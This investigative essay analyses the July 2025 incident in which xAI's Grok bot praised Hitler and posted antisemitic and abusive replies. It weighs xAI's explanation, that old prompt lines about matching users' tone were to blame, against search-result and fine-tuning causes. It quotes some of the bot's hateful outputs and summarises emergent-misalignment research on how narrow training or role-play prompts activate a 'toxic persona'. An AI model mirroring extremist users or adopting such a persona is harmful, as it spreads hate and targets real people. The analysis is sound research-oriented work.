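Some of Grok's actual posts look like tone-matching. When a user asked which historical figure could deal with "this problem", Grok's answer praising Hitler ended with "every damn time", the phrase it had used about the surname Steinberg. The U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), a letter from members of Congress, said that the bot had repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour, but gave no source for the count. Tone-matching could produce repetition on that scale if users kept bringing the phrase into new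 threads or if Grok's searches kept finding it. Within a single thread, Grok could keep repeating the phrase just by matching its own earlier replies.

### The repairs xAI announced

xAI said that it had removed the deprecated code and deleted the added instructions. It had also "refactored the entire system to prevent further abuse". To refactor software normally means to reorganise its code while keeping its function the same, but xAI did not say what it had reorganised or how this would prevent abuse.

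The company said it had then retested the bot from end to end, using simulations of the threads that had set off the offensive replies. That is a sensible way to check whether the fault has gone, but it is less useful for finding other faults because it only covers provocations xAI already knew about. xAI also said it had added further checks before release and "observability systems", tools for seeing what software is doing while it runs. It did not mention the filter it had announced on 8 July.

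xAI also promised to publish the bot's new system prompt on GitHub. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* quotes the revised text. Grok was to search for sources representing all sides of a controversial question and to assume that opinions from the media and from X users were biased. It could ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer to a political question, and it was to avoid engaging directly with users who seemed to be manipulating or provoking it. But the prompt still included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were "well substantiated with empirical evidence". Willison reported that xAI changed the prompts again on 15 July to deal with separate problems in Grok 4.

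These measures cover a gap in xAI's May promises. After the "white genocide" replies, xAI had said that employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without review. But the July update, by the company's account, changed the code that assembles the prompt. A reviewer who checked only the wording of the current prompt could have approved the update without seeing the old lines.

### What the apology left out

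xAI did not say who had made the update, what it was for, or why the old instructions were still in the code. In February the company had blamed an employee, and in May it had at least implied that one was responsible. In July it blamed a "change" that "triggered an unintended action", and no person appeared in the account at all. If this was an ordinary software mistake, the name of the engineer would matter little. The purpose of the update would still be worth knowing, since it would help to show whether xAI had been trying to change the bot's politics.

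xAI also described its testing in the thread, but only in general terms. It first tests a new language model for "raw intelligence and general hygiene". It then connects the model to the @grok bot and tests the two together, along with the system prompt and search tools. This includes red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. As described, both stages begin with a new model, but the company insisted that the update of 7 July had nothing to do with the model. xAI did not say whether the tests were skipped for this update or were run and missed the problem.

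The members of Congress asked on 21 July what tests xAI completes before an update, whether any of them look for antisemitism, whether there had been warning signs before release, and what had become of the checks promised in May. Their questions concerned the update that Musk had announced on 4 July, not the one that xAI blamed. xAI had meanwhile released Grok 4 without a system card, the safety report that AI companies usually publish with a new model. Nolan (2025) reported on 17 July that xAI claimed to have evaluated the model internally but gave no details.

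xAI's most important omission was the results of its ablations, because the case against the three lines depends on them. It did not say how many threads it tested, how it decided that a reply was bad, or how often bad replies appeared with and without each line. If 10 replies in 100 were offensive with all eleven instructions and 2 in 100 were offensive without the line about tone, that would be strong evidence against the line, but a fall from 10 to 9 might be chance.

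Even good results would need careful interpretation, because instructions can work together. If "maximally based" and "tell it like it is" have much the same effect, removing either one changes little while the other remains, so a test that removes one line at a time could miss the effect of both. Eleven instructions can be combined in 2,048 ways, including the case with none. xAI would not have had to test every combination, but it would have had to test some, and the phrase "multiple ablations and experiments" does not show whether it did.

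The company was also vague about the harm. It apologised for "horrific behavior" and referred to "hate speech" and "extremist views", but it did not use the word "antisemitic" or mention Hitler. It did not apologise by name to Will Stancil or anyone else Grok had abused, or say how many posts it had deleted. It also did not discuss the replies about Jewish executives in Hollywood, which Grok had posted before the update.

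xAI did not return to the subject of training either, although it had raised it on 8 July. Musk did so on the day of the apology, when he complained of "garbage" in the foundation model that a system prompt could not fix, according to the technology site Maginative.

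## Can a few lines of instruction make a chatbot praise Hitler?

xAI's three lines and Musk's "garbage" in the model are different diagnoses, but they are compatible, because the same lines could be harmless with one model and disastrous with another.

Nobody outside xAI appears to have published a test of those lines on Grok 3, the model behind the bot at the time. A proper test would be hard because it would require the same version of the model, the rest of that night's prompt and the original threads, and xAI has deleted many of the replies in those threads. The evidence therefore has to come from tests of other instructions, records of how the bot normally behaves, and experiments on other companies' models.

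### The same questions under different prompts

The New York Times came closest to such a test in an analysis published in September 2025. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes the method. Reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through its API, which programmers use to send requests to a model. They sent the questions with the system prompts that xAI had used at various points between May and July, to recreate older versions of the bot.

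One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to say which "without neutral statistics". The 6 July prompt included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and with that prompt Grok answered that the left had been "associated with more violent incidents".

By the 11 July version, more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, according to a Times passage in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. Probably no one at xAI wanted that leftward shift, which shows how loosely a prompt controls a model.

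The shift in Grok's answers was not steady either. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* notes that xAI's first update after the Hitler posts moved the answers sharply to the left, and that the company reversed this days later. With the 8 July prompt, Grok said there were "potentially infinite" genders, but with the 11 July prompt it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said that scientifically there were two.

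The reporters also tried "Unprompted Grok", a business product that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. So most of the slant seems to have come from the prompt rather than training, at least in the model the Times used. On the morning of 8 July, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) had already reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that Lucas Hansen of the non-profit CivAI blamed the prompt for the tilt.

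A change of opinion about political violence is much less extreme than praise for Hitler. The 6 July prompt contained the "politically incorrect" line that many people blamed for the scandal, but the answer The Decoder quotes from it is one an ordinary partisan might give. The Times also asked survey questions without a hostile thread before them. xAI has never published the bot's full prompt from the sixteen hours, so the test almost certainly did not cover it.

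*Don't Change My View* reports a more formal experiment with similar limits. Paul Kröger and Emilio Barkett of Columbia University gave Grok 4 the prompt that xAI had published for it, then a version they had rewritten to favour a conservative Christian outlook. They asked general questions about politics, society and religion under both prompts and used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They concluded that the prompts were different if the averages of the two groups of answers differed by more than random shuffling would produce.

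The method detected all 37 altered cases and raised no false alarm in 13 cases where the prompt was the same. So a modest edit to a long, real prompt changes what Grok 4 writes. But Kröger and Barkett note that the method is so sensitive that even spelling mistakes in a prompt can trigger it. The method also can't show how far an edit could push the model towards extremism. They also wanted to test the prompt behind an earlier Grok scandal, but xAI never released it.

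### Would one line be enough?

Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told PolitiFact that a single sentence in a prompt could fundamentally change a chatbot's responses. thezvi, writing before xAI's apology, did not believe that the "politically incorrect" line alone could have caused Grok's posts. He was "very confident" that adding it to the prompts of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have had the same effect. He thought it natural to presume that fine-tuning was responsible, with the prompt changes "helping things along".

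xAI ended up blaming other lines, including one that told the bot to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. In a thread full of neo-Nazis, that instruction is much more dangerous than permission to be politically incorrect. So thezvi's doubt about the published line doesn't contradict xAI's account, and may even support it.

His comparison with other chatbots is harder to dismiss, because the three lines look fairly innocent too. If ChatGPT would have ignored them, something about Grok must have made it more susceptible, perhaps its lighter guardrails. Grok's training would then be part of the cause, even if xAI had not changed the model that night.

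Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher whose posts thezvi reprinted, explained why a prompt might produce something so strange. AI companies train their chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and Roon said it was hard to make a model trained this way even "centrist". An operator can tell it to be right-wing, but then it becomes "a clownish insecure bundle of internal contradictions", because the prompt conflicts with the style, general outlook and sense of what is taboo that training has already fixed. Roon thought a company would need thousands of examples of "tasteful responses to touchy questions" to do the job well.

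Roon was drawing on professional experience, not an experiment, but some of the evidence fits. Grok admitted its mistake about "Cindy Steinberg" and then repeated it. In the Times test, the same prompts inconsistently moved Grok to the right on the economy and to the left on abortion. But many of its answers in that test were coherent conservative ones, so prompting against a model's training does not always make it incoherent.

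### What the thread and the search results contribute

Grok reads other people's posts before it answers, and on 8 July many of those posts came from people who wanted it to say something vile. @GrokSet, which Migliarini and colleagues published in February 2026, collects 182,707 threads from March to early October 2025 and shows how Grok usually responded to such people.

A program called Detoxify picked out the 366 toxic replies. It scores a text between 0 and 1 for general toxicity and for particular kinds, such as threats and insults. In most categories a reply needed a score above 0.9 to count. Detoxify classed 150 of the replies as obscene, 117 as generally toxic, 63 as insults and 36 as sexually explicit, and it found no threats.

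Migliarini and colleagues blame "shallow alignment" for the bot playing characters and copying abusive users. The model treats a style as another instruction, which takes precedence over the rules about content. They found no case in which it complied with a plainly dangerous request, such as one for bomb-making instructions.

That is close to the mechanism xAI described, and it comes from researchers with no stake in the company's explanation. But the bot copied users' tone in this way over seven months, and the result was almost always swearing. It also resisted some antisemitic bait. One user in the collection asked how a cartoon heroine would deal with a supposed Jewish plot, a question much like the one about which historical figure could deal with "this problem". Grok answered this one very differently. It described how brave and kind the heroine was, then pointed out that the part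 about Jews had no place in the show.

The collection is still a poor guide to what Grok posted on 8 July. In July the researchers aimed to collect only about 600 conversations a day. At the rate Grok was posting, a sample of that size would contain about one in every 250 offensive replies, even if X had deleted none of them. Detoxify also checked for attacks on particular groups only after a reply had scored above 0.9 for general toxicity, which helps explain how it could miss polite praise of Hitler. The version of Detoxify the researchers used covered English and six other languages, but not Polish, the language of the abuse aimed at Donald Tusk.

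*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) later tested whether a user's sympathy for the Nazis is enough to change a chatbot's view of them. Researchers had a user remark that history judges the Nazis too harshly, then pressed six systems on whether Nazism was evil. An unequivocal yes scored 10, and Grok scored 10 at every turn, whether the user was sympathetic to the Nazis or neutral. For all six systems, the average changed by at most 0.27, and none of the 2,608 answers fell below the midpoint of the scale.

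The Grok in that experiment was more than a year newer than the one that praised Hitler, and it was talking to one person, not replying in a thread of other people's posts. Still, the result shows that a chatbot does not necessarily drift towards a user's extremism. Explicit orders are more effective than hints. Hadas Gold of CNN got a paid version of Grok to adopt a "white nationalist tone" by asking for one, although Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt 'White Nationalist Tone' During Experiment* adds that "it took some trying".

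Search results could have had a similar influence to the thread. thezvi quotes X user Wyatt Walls, who noticed that xAI had recently removed prompt lines urging caution about X posts and web results. If Grok then treated any post it found as a reliable source, it could have picked up claims from far-right accounts discussing it. thezvi thought this would explain some but not all of Grok's posts. Willison recorded on 15 July that xAI had told Grok 4 not to trust the web or X on questions about its own identity, to fix what he called "the Hitler surname problem".

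Grok may get into the loop of building on its own replies even without an instruction about tone. According to thezvi, once the model has produced something like a sly remark about Jewish surnames, it has to predict what the writer of such a remark would say next, which is often worse.

Still, X always has provocation and bad sources, so something about the bot must have made it more responsive to them that week.

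### Training and emergent misalignment

Many commentators suspected that xAI had changed the model itself. Arthur B, an X user whom thezvi quotes, joked that the company "must have trained the new Grok on insecure code", a reference to an experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues published earlier in 2025.

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. None of the examples concerned politics. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. When asked which historical figures it would invite to a dinner party, it sometimes chose leading Nazis. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

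*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that 7.5% of a model's answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 0.2% after training on secure code. The difference depended heavily on the question. The model's average alignment score was 32 percentage points lower than the control's when it was asked for its wish, 30 points lower when it was asked what it would do as ruler of the world, and only four points lower on the dinner party question. So a misaligned model sometimes names Nazis as dinner guests, but it usually answers that question normally.

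Training on material other than code can have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and each subject produced broad misalignment. When a user wanted money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised the share of misaligned answers from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B from zero to 40.7%. The percentages from these studies are not directly comparable, because the researchers used different questions and different standards for misalignment.

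#### The villain in the model

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks up a network's activity into separate features, each associated with a certain kind of text. They searched 2.1 million features for those that became more active after the bad training. They then strengthened or weakened these one at a time and watched how the answers changed.

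The most influential feature, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona", normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model began to talk like a comically evil character. Weakening it in the misaligned models made malicious answers rarer. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm.

They suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters, some of them nasty, during its early training on huge amounts of text. If engineers then reward it for giving bad advice, the easiest adjustment is to make it more like a character who would give bad advice. The model then picks up that character's other habits too.

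*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested this idea by blocking a model's internal signals for such a character during harmful fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen signals left it at 27.5%. Adding the character's signals to a model that had not been fine-tuned made that model misaligned as well.

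Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature also responds strongly to jailbreaks, which are prompts that users write to get round a model's rules, and particularly to those that ask the model to play a character. A prompt can therefore activate the same persona as bad training, without changing the weights. An operator's system prompt might do this by accident. "MechaHitler", with its boasts about being "based", resembles a comically evil character, but nobody has published measurements of what was happening inside Grok.

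#### How much of this applies to Grok?

These experiments show that a company could unintentionally produce something like the July posts by training a model on material that seemed to have little to do with Nazism. They don't show how xAI trained Grok. Arthur B's more serious guess was that xAI had tried to extract a political ideology from clusters of X users whom Musk follows. xAI has not said what it did with the "politically incorrect" facts that Musk had asked X users to send in.

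There are reasons to be cautious about this theory, even as a possibility. Most of the experiments used examples that a language model had deliberately written to be wrong. When Wang and colleagues trained models on text by real people, they saw broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the new one had become slightly incoherent. The proportion of wrong examples also mattered. Mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers in the training data were wrong, but with code it took three quarters. A few false claims from X users, mixed into much more ordinary material, might have had very little effect.

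Researchers also disagree about the effect itself. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found it "considerably more brittle" than earlier work had implied. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but this quick correction depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data and disappeared when the researchers evened out the lengths. They suspect that such superficial features also produce some of the reported misalignment. As of November 2026, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), why such narrow training has such wide effects "remains contested".

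The closest parallel to MechaHitler is a set of models that researchers fine-tuned on harmless personal facts that happen to fit Hitler's biography. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) retested them. With no system prompt, they identified themselves as Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11% of the time. With various system prompts, the rate of misaligned answers ranged from 3% to 19%. So even when training is clearly the cause, the prompt can change how often misaligned answers appear by a factor of about six.

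### What each cause predicts

The three explanations lead to different expectations about where the bad answers should appear and when they should stop.

| Main cause | Private Grok chat | Start and end | Answers to harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the @grok bot | Normal, because it has a separate prompt | Sudden, when xAI adds and removes the lines | Blunter and more opinionated on many subjects |
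| Threads and search results | Normal, unless a user pastes in similar material | Depends on what people are posting | Normal in calm threads |
| Training | Also affected, if it runs on the same trained model | Lasts until xAI replaces or retrains the model | Occasionally malicious, even about money or health |

Grok's private chat reportedly behaved normally in July, which counts against a fault in a model that both services shared. It doesn't rule out a fault in the public bot's model, because xAI could have fine-tuned a separate version for that bot.

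A fault caused by training can also appear in one setting and stay hidden in another. *Conditional misalignment* describes models trained on insecure code written for teaching purposes, which gave misaligned answers to some questions when the test resembled their training material. If xAI had trained Grok on public arguments from X, the damage might likewise show up mainly in public arguments on X, and a few ordinary questions in the private chat would not reveal it.

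Timing can help distinguish a prompt edit from retraining, if the exact times are known. Retraining is usually slower, but Wang and colleagues reduced one model's misaligned answers to 0.1% with only 120 examples of secure code, which a company could do within a day. xAI could therefore have made either repair in the four days it took to bring the bot back. If the posts had stopped as soon as engineers deleted text from the prompt, with the model still running, that would be much better evidence that the prompt was the cause. In July xAI turned the whole bot off, so nobody outside the company saw whether the posts would have stopped that way.

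Harmless requests would reveal more than provocative ones about whether bad training or the prompt was at fault. After bad training, a model may recommend a crime to someone who is short of money, even if nobody has mentioned politics. A prompt that tells a model to be blunt and match the tone of a conversation should do the most damage in threads that are already hostile. In July, journalists and users were collecting posts about Jews and Hitler, and few were checking whether Grok had also started giving bad advice on unrelated subjects such as cars.

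xAI's own word for the old instructions, "deprecated", suggests another test. If the instructions had once been in regular use, the bot must have answered people under them before. If it had behaved well at that time, with the same kind of users, the lines would not be a sufficient cause, and something else must have changed by July. xAI has not said when the instructions were in use or which version of the model they went with.

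The causes could also have worked together. Suppose training had left Grok with little resistance to playing a villain, the restored lines instructed it to match a thread's tone, and neo-Nazis set that tone. xAI could then remove one line at a time, see the bad replies stop, and correctly report that the lines had caused them. But the model would still have that weakness, and a different prompt could expose it again.

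## Does the record support xAI's explanation?

Many parts of xAI's explanation can be checked against dates. xAI said the trouble began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025. By then Musk had been complaining about Grok's politics for about a month, and xAI had rewritten the bot's published instructions the day before.

### What Musk wanted in June

In early June, a user told Musk that "leftist indoctrination" had manipulated Grok. "I know," Musk replied. "Working on fixing that this week." NBC News quoted the exchange in *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot, seems to get right-wing update*.

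A sharper disagreement followed the murder of Melissa Hortman and her husband in the middle of the month. *Inside Elon Musk's Grok* (Berkowitz, 2025) reports that Musk called the far left "murderously violent" and that Grok told several users the evidence did not support this. When a user asked which side had been more violent since 2016, Grok said right-wing violence had been "more frequent and deadly". Musk called the answer a "major fail" and "objectively false". He wrote that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and that he was working on it.

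His remedy was new training data. On 20 June he said that xAI would use its next model, Grok 3.5 or perhaps 4, to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", and then retrain on the result. *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok* (Ngo, 2025) quotes his complaint that there is "far too much garbage" in any foundation model trained on uncorrected data. A foundation model is the large general model that a company trains before fine-tuning it and writing prompts for it. At about the same time, Musk asked X users for "divisive facts for @Grok training", as quoted in Neowin's *Musk disables Grok's text generation after 'anti-woke' chatbot praises Hitler*.

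These posts show that Musk wanted Grok to sound less left-wing and meant to do this through training. They don't show that xAI had retrained the model behind the July posts. He planned the change for the next model, and Grok 4 replaced Grok 3 only on 9 July, the day after the scandal. This argument has a gap, because Musk said on 4 July that xAI had already improved Grok "significantly", and xAI did not say in its apology what that improvement was.

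### The published changes of 6 and 8 July

xAI added new lines to Grok's prompts on GitHub at 7:01 p.m. Eastern time on Sunday, 6 July, according to a Verge article, *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*. For questions about current events or statistics, xAI instructed Grok to find "diverse sources representing all parties" and "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Its answers were to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as the claims were "well substantiated".

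Retellings often leave out the condition that claims be substantiated. Read literally, it rules out most of what Grok posted two days later, since nobody can substantiate the idea that people with Jewish surnames are behind every outrage. But a language model has no separate procedure for checking whether a claim is substantiated, so Grok could treat a think tank's opinion or a popular post as substantiation.

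Under the new prompt, Grok gave the answer Musk had wanted in June. When The New York Times later put the question about political violence to Grok with the 6 July prompt, Grok named the left, The Decoder reported. This shift was probably intended, even if what followed was an accident.

Accounts differ slightly on when the prompt changed. Lucas Hansen of CivAI told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it changed on Monday, 7 July, but he may have meant a different edit, since eWeek mentions several updates between Sunday and Tuesday. The time on GitHub shows only when xAI posted its copy, and the bot could have been using the new lines for hours or days by then.

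On 8 July xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line from Grok's published prompt. The line was still there when Jay Peters of The Verge wrote *Grok stops posting text after flood of antisemitism and Hitler praise*, and the bot had already stopped answering in text by then. At 9:50 p.m. Eastern time Peters added that the line was gone. Its removal after the shutdown suggests that somebody at xAI suspected the line that evening.

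The apology four days later did not mention the line permitting politically incorrect claims, and the revised prompt contained nearly the same instruction. xAI's tests may have cleared the line, but the company did not say that it had tested it. xAI said the update "appended" old instructions, so the bot presumably received both those and the new lines of 6 July. Permission to be politically incorrect and an order not to fear offending people would have reinforced each other.

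### Which posts fall inside the sixteen hours?

According to xAI, the faulty update was live from about 2 a.m. to 6:13 p.m. Eastern time on 8 July, or until 3:13 p.m. in California. In Warsaw, this was from about 8 a.m. until 12:13 a.m. on 9 July, and in Istanbul from about 9 a.m. until 1:13 a.m.

| Post | Reported date or time | Inside the window? |
|---|---|---|
| Replies about Hollywood and "Jewish executives" | 5 and 6 July | No, more than a day too early |
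| "Cindy Steinberg" and the praise of Hitler | 8 July | Yes, unless posted between midnight and 2 a.m. Eastern time |
| Violent replies about Will Stancil | 8 July | Yes, with the same reservation |
| Abuse of Donald Tusk | 8 July | Yes, if posted after 8 a.m. in Warsaw |
| Insults to Erdoğan and Atatürk | Late on 8 July | Yes |
| Grok's reply condemning Hitler | About 6 p.m. Eastern time, 8 July | Yes, just before the end |
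| The notice about removing posts | About 7 p.m. Eastern time, 8 July | No, after the shutdown |

Most reports give a date but no hour. The gangster story about Tusk that Notes from Poland embedded is dated 8 July, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye launches probe into AI chatbot Grok over hateful content* dates the Turkish posts to "late on July 8".

Apart from the Hollywood replies, the record fits xAI's explanation well, but the fit deserves limited weight because xAI chose the starting time after an investigation, when it already knew when the worst posts had appeared. A post from 7 July praising Hitler would count heavily against the account. None of the dated examples in the press coverage is that early, though X deleted many posts and nobody outside the company has a full set. The end of the window has better support, because journalists saw the text replies stop on the afternoon of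 8 July, Pacific time. xAI's statement that it "disabled" the bot at 3:13 p.m. was perhaps too strong, since Peters described the bot as still posting images in an article that also quotes the notice from about 4 p.m. Pacific time.

The hours before the window support xAI's explanation more strongly. By the time the update went live, the "politically incorrect" line had been public for 31 hours. Reporters were watching Grok closely during that time and found a rightward tilt and the Hollywood thread. If the published line had been enough to produce MechaHitler, somebody should have got a similar answer on Monday. Stancil's experience also fits, since he saw the bot refuse violent requests around 6 July and grant them on 8 July.

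The delay may have occurred because Grok was already vulnerable on Monday and users needed a day to find out, but a change to the bot itself is the simpler explanation. The remark about the Steinberg surname delighted extremists, who then came to Grok in large numbers with their own requests. They could have turned a few bad replies into hundreds within hours without any new fault in the software. But their arrival doesn't explain as well why Grok also started swearing at politicians in Polish and insulting Atatürk in Turkey on the same day, since those replies had different audiences and targets.

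Grok's disavowal at about 6 p.m. Eastern time condemned "Nazism and Hitler unequivocally", as Czopek reported. If xAI's times are right, the old instructions were still in place then, so they evidently did not make Grok express Nazi views consistently. That is what one would expect of lines about matching the tone of a conversation, since many of the people writing to Grok by then were appalled.

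### The Hollywood replies came first

The update cannot have caused the replies about Hollywood. The Verge article places the thread between Musk's announcement on Friday and the publication of the new prompt on Sunday evening. The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* notes that Gizmodo had already reported on the exchange on Sunday. The last of the quoted replies therefore came well over 24 hours before the start of the period xAI gave for the update.

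Grok also returned to its claim about "Jewish executives" more than once. It defended the claim when users objected, writing, "Stating verifiable facts about Hollywood's leadership isn't Nazism—it's history." When someone then asked whether white men dominated Hollywood, Grok brought the subject back to Jewish executives, whom it called "overrepresented". NBC News reported these answers in a story that doesn't mention Hitler, which suggests that it was written before Grok's posts about him became news.

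The same story also reports that when a user asked whether Musk had ever met Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender, Grok answered as if it were Musk: "I visited Epstein's NYC home once briefly". Nothing in the eleven instructions or the published lines of 6 July would obviously lead to that answer. Something else about the bot seems to have been wrong, or at least different, that weekend.

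Whether the record supports xAI's account depends on how broadly the account is read. The apology was headed as an update on "what happened on July 8th", and xAI never wrote that the old instructions had caused every antisemitic reply since the upgrade. Read narrowly, the account is consistent with the Hollywood thread, but it then explains only an escalation, and not why Grok was repeating an old conspiracy theory three days earlier. Engadget described the turn towards antisemitism as having happened "over the last couple days", which the apology does not mention.

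The deliberate prompt change is an obvious possible cause of the weekend's posts, if it went live before xAI published it. Grok's wording is slight evidence of its influence. Asked whether Hollywood was full of propaganda, Grok replied that this was "substantiated by extensive critiques", and in the next answer it wrote, "Critics substantiate that this overrepresentation influences content". thezvi reprinted both replies. The new prompt asked for claims that were "well substantiated", and models often repeat words from their instructions. But Grok may already have used the word often. A search of its earlier replies for "substantiate" would show how unusual it was.

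The contrast with June, when Grok had called claims of "Jewish control" antisemitic myths, is also weak evidence of a change in the bot, because it compares only one answer from each month. NBC News pointed out that the July reply answered a different question. Grok was also inconsistent on other subjects. On the same day it told one user that people had died in Texas partly because Trump had cut the weather service, and told another that the cuts had probably not made matters worse. The run of follow-up replies is somewhat stronger evidence, though once Grok had taken a position, its earlier answers may have made it more likely to repeat it.

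### The line that was never published

xAI had promised in May to publish its prompts, so anyone should have been able to find the old instructions. But as Willison found, the blamed line about not being afraid to offend people appears nowhere in the history of the published files. Gruber, who writes the technology weblog Daring Fireball, drew a blunt conclusion. Publication had been xAI's main argument for trusting it after the "white genocide" replies, and "turns out they don't publish all of them".

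Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版,Chat、Search、DeepSearch 全功能通通带回家!* (2025), on a Chinese developers' site, preserves a copy of the prompts as they stood on 16 May 2025. The copy contains none of the three lines xAI blamed, but it does contain other parts of the old instructions. The passage that begins "You are extremely skeptical" matches the @grok bot's May prompt word for word. "Avoid stating the obvious or simple reactions" comes from the prompt for a separate button that explains posts. That prompt also included an instruction to give "truthful and based insights".

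This overlap makes it likely that the instructions in the apology were genuine xAI text, but it does not show when they were written. The company could have used them before May and then shortened them, or somebody could have assembled them later from existing phrases.

If the instructions date from before mid-May, Willison would not have found the missing line because the published history began later. The bot had been answering tags since early March, so about ten weeks of its prompts were never public. "Deprecated" would also be an accurate word for instructions from that period. Gruber's conclusion would then be too harsh about xAI's intentions, although he would still be right that the published files did not match the instructions the bot was using on 8 July.

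The May prompt also shows where such text might have been. It tells Grok that it has "access to an analysis of the post" and should write its reply from that, so an earlier step had read the post and produced an analysis, which the software inserted into the prompt. The published file covers only how Grok writes the final reply. An "upstream code path" could easily contain further instructions that appear in no file on GitHub. xAI may have changed this arrangement by July, but the design makes its explanation more plausible than it would be if Grok worked from a single page of rules.

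If the bot did use these lines in the spring, it should have matched hostile tones then too. Bobek and colleagues' sample covers those months, so researchers could search it for such replies.

### Musk's "garbage"

On 12 July, the day of the apology, Musk wrote in a post reproduced by Maginative that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both a "woke" chatbot and "mechahitler". He said he had "spent several hours trying to solve this with the system prompt", but found "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He expected the next foundation model, V7, to be much better.

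xAI had just announced that the cause was independent of the model and that it had deleted the offending text. Yet Elon Musk, the head of the company, was still struggling with the prompt and blaming the model. This seems to contradict the apology, since it is odd that he would still be doing so if deleting the text had solved the problem.

xAI's statement and Musk's can both be true. xAI used "independent of the underlying language model" to describe the update, while Musk was describing what the model contributes under any prompt. He had also used almost the same words on 20 June, before the MechaHitler posts, when he was complaining that Grok was too left-wing. On 13 July he added that the internet holds "a vast mountain" of bad left-wing writing and a much smaller one of bad right-wing writing, with "not much in the middle". So he may have been talking about the general difficulty of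 making a chatbot centrist. The New York Times tests fit that reading, since Grok still leaned left on social topics after xAI's prompt changes had moved many of its other answers to the right. It is also unclear which model he had been working on, because Grok 4 had come out on 9 July.

Still, Musk's post mentioned MechaHitler by name as well as left-wing bias. At the least, he thought the model could go to either extreme and that a prompt could not reliably stop it. Patrick Hall had made a similar point to NPR on 9 July, saying the toxic posts did not surprise him because companies first train such models on unfiltered text from the internet. Musk's post makes the repair sound provisional, rather than complete as the apology implies.

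### Fine-tuning or retrieval?

Some observers thought that xAI had changed more than Grok's instructions. When Grok cited the conservative Heritage Foundation against the Democrats, one user quoted by thezvi noticed that the published prompts had not changed and suspected a change in how Grok retrieved sources. Its sourcing does look unusual, since Berkowitz found that it also cited Heritage for its claim that Trump's cuts had contributed to the Texas deaths. A simple instruction to favour the right would be unlikely to produce that claim. It seems more likely that Grok had begun to favour certain sources, whatever the claim.

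Wyatt Walls noticed that around 6 July xAI had removed some cautions about search results. He probably meant the instruction in the May copy that Grok should treat what it was given as "a first-pass internet search". The same copy added, "The results are NOT your beliefs." Removing this instruction would matter, and xAI did not discuss it in the apology. But the removal came too early to explain why Grok's posts got so much worse on 8 July.

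The case for fine-tuning rests mostly on Musk's statements. He asked for training data in June, announced an improvement on 4 July that did not appear in the published prompt, and wrote about the model again on 12 July. Walls thought Musk's posts suggested that xAI was fine-tuning the bot. thezvi suggested that heavy training might have taught Grok to take on "the perspective and persona of the context around it". The result would look just like the tone-matching that xAI attributed to its instructions, so screenshots are not enough to distinguish the two. No dated document shows that xAI deployed a newly trained model for the bot that week.

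However, xAI's explanation accounts for several facts with a single cause. The private chat reportedly behaved normally, which is expected if only the public bot's software had changed. The abuse appeared in several countries within a day, and the bot became willing to do things it had recently refused. Swearing back at Polish users and joining in with neo-Nazis are both ways of matching users' tone. For 8 July itself, no other explanation fits the dates better. A model swap on the same night could fit them equally well, but there is no direct evidence of one.

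The company's explanation is also convenient, because an accidental update leaves nobody to blame and draws attention away from the lines xAI added on purpose two days earlier. That does not make the account false, and xAI did publish the old instructions, which were embarrassing. But xAI has not documented the parts of its account that favour it most.

### Confirmed and unconfirmed parts

Outside evidence confirms that xAI changed the published prompt on 6 July and removed the best-known line on 8 July. It also confirms that the most extreme posts with known dates appeared on 8 July, and that the bot's text replies stopped at about the time xAI gave. xAI's list of old instructions is credible because it matches phrases in the May prompts. Reports agree that the private chat was unaffected, although nobody seems to have tested it systematically while the public bot was producing the extremist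 posts.

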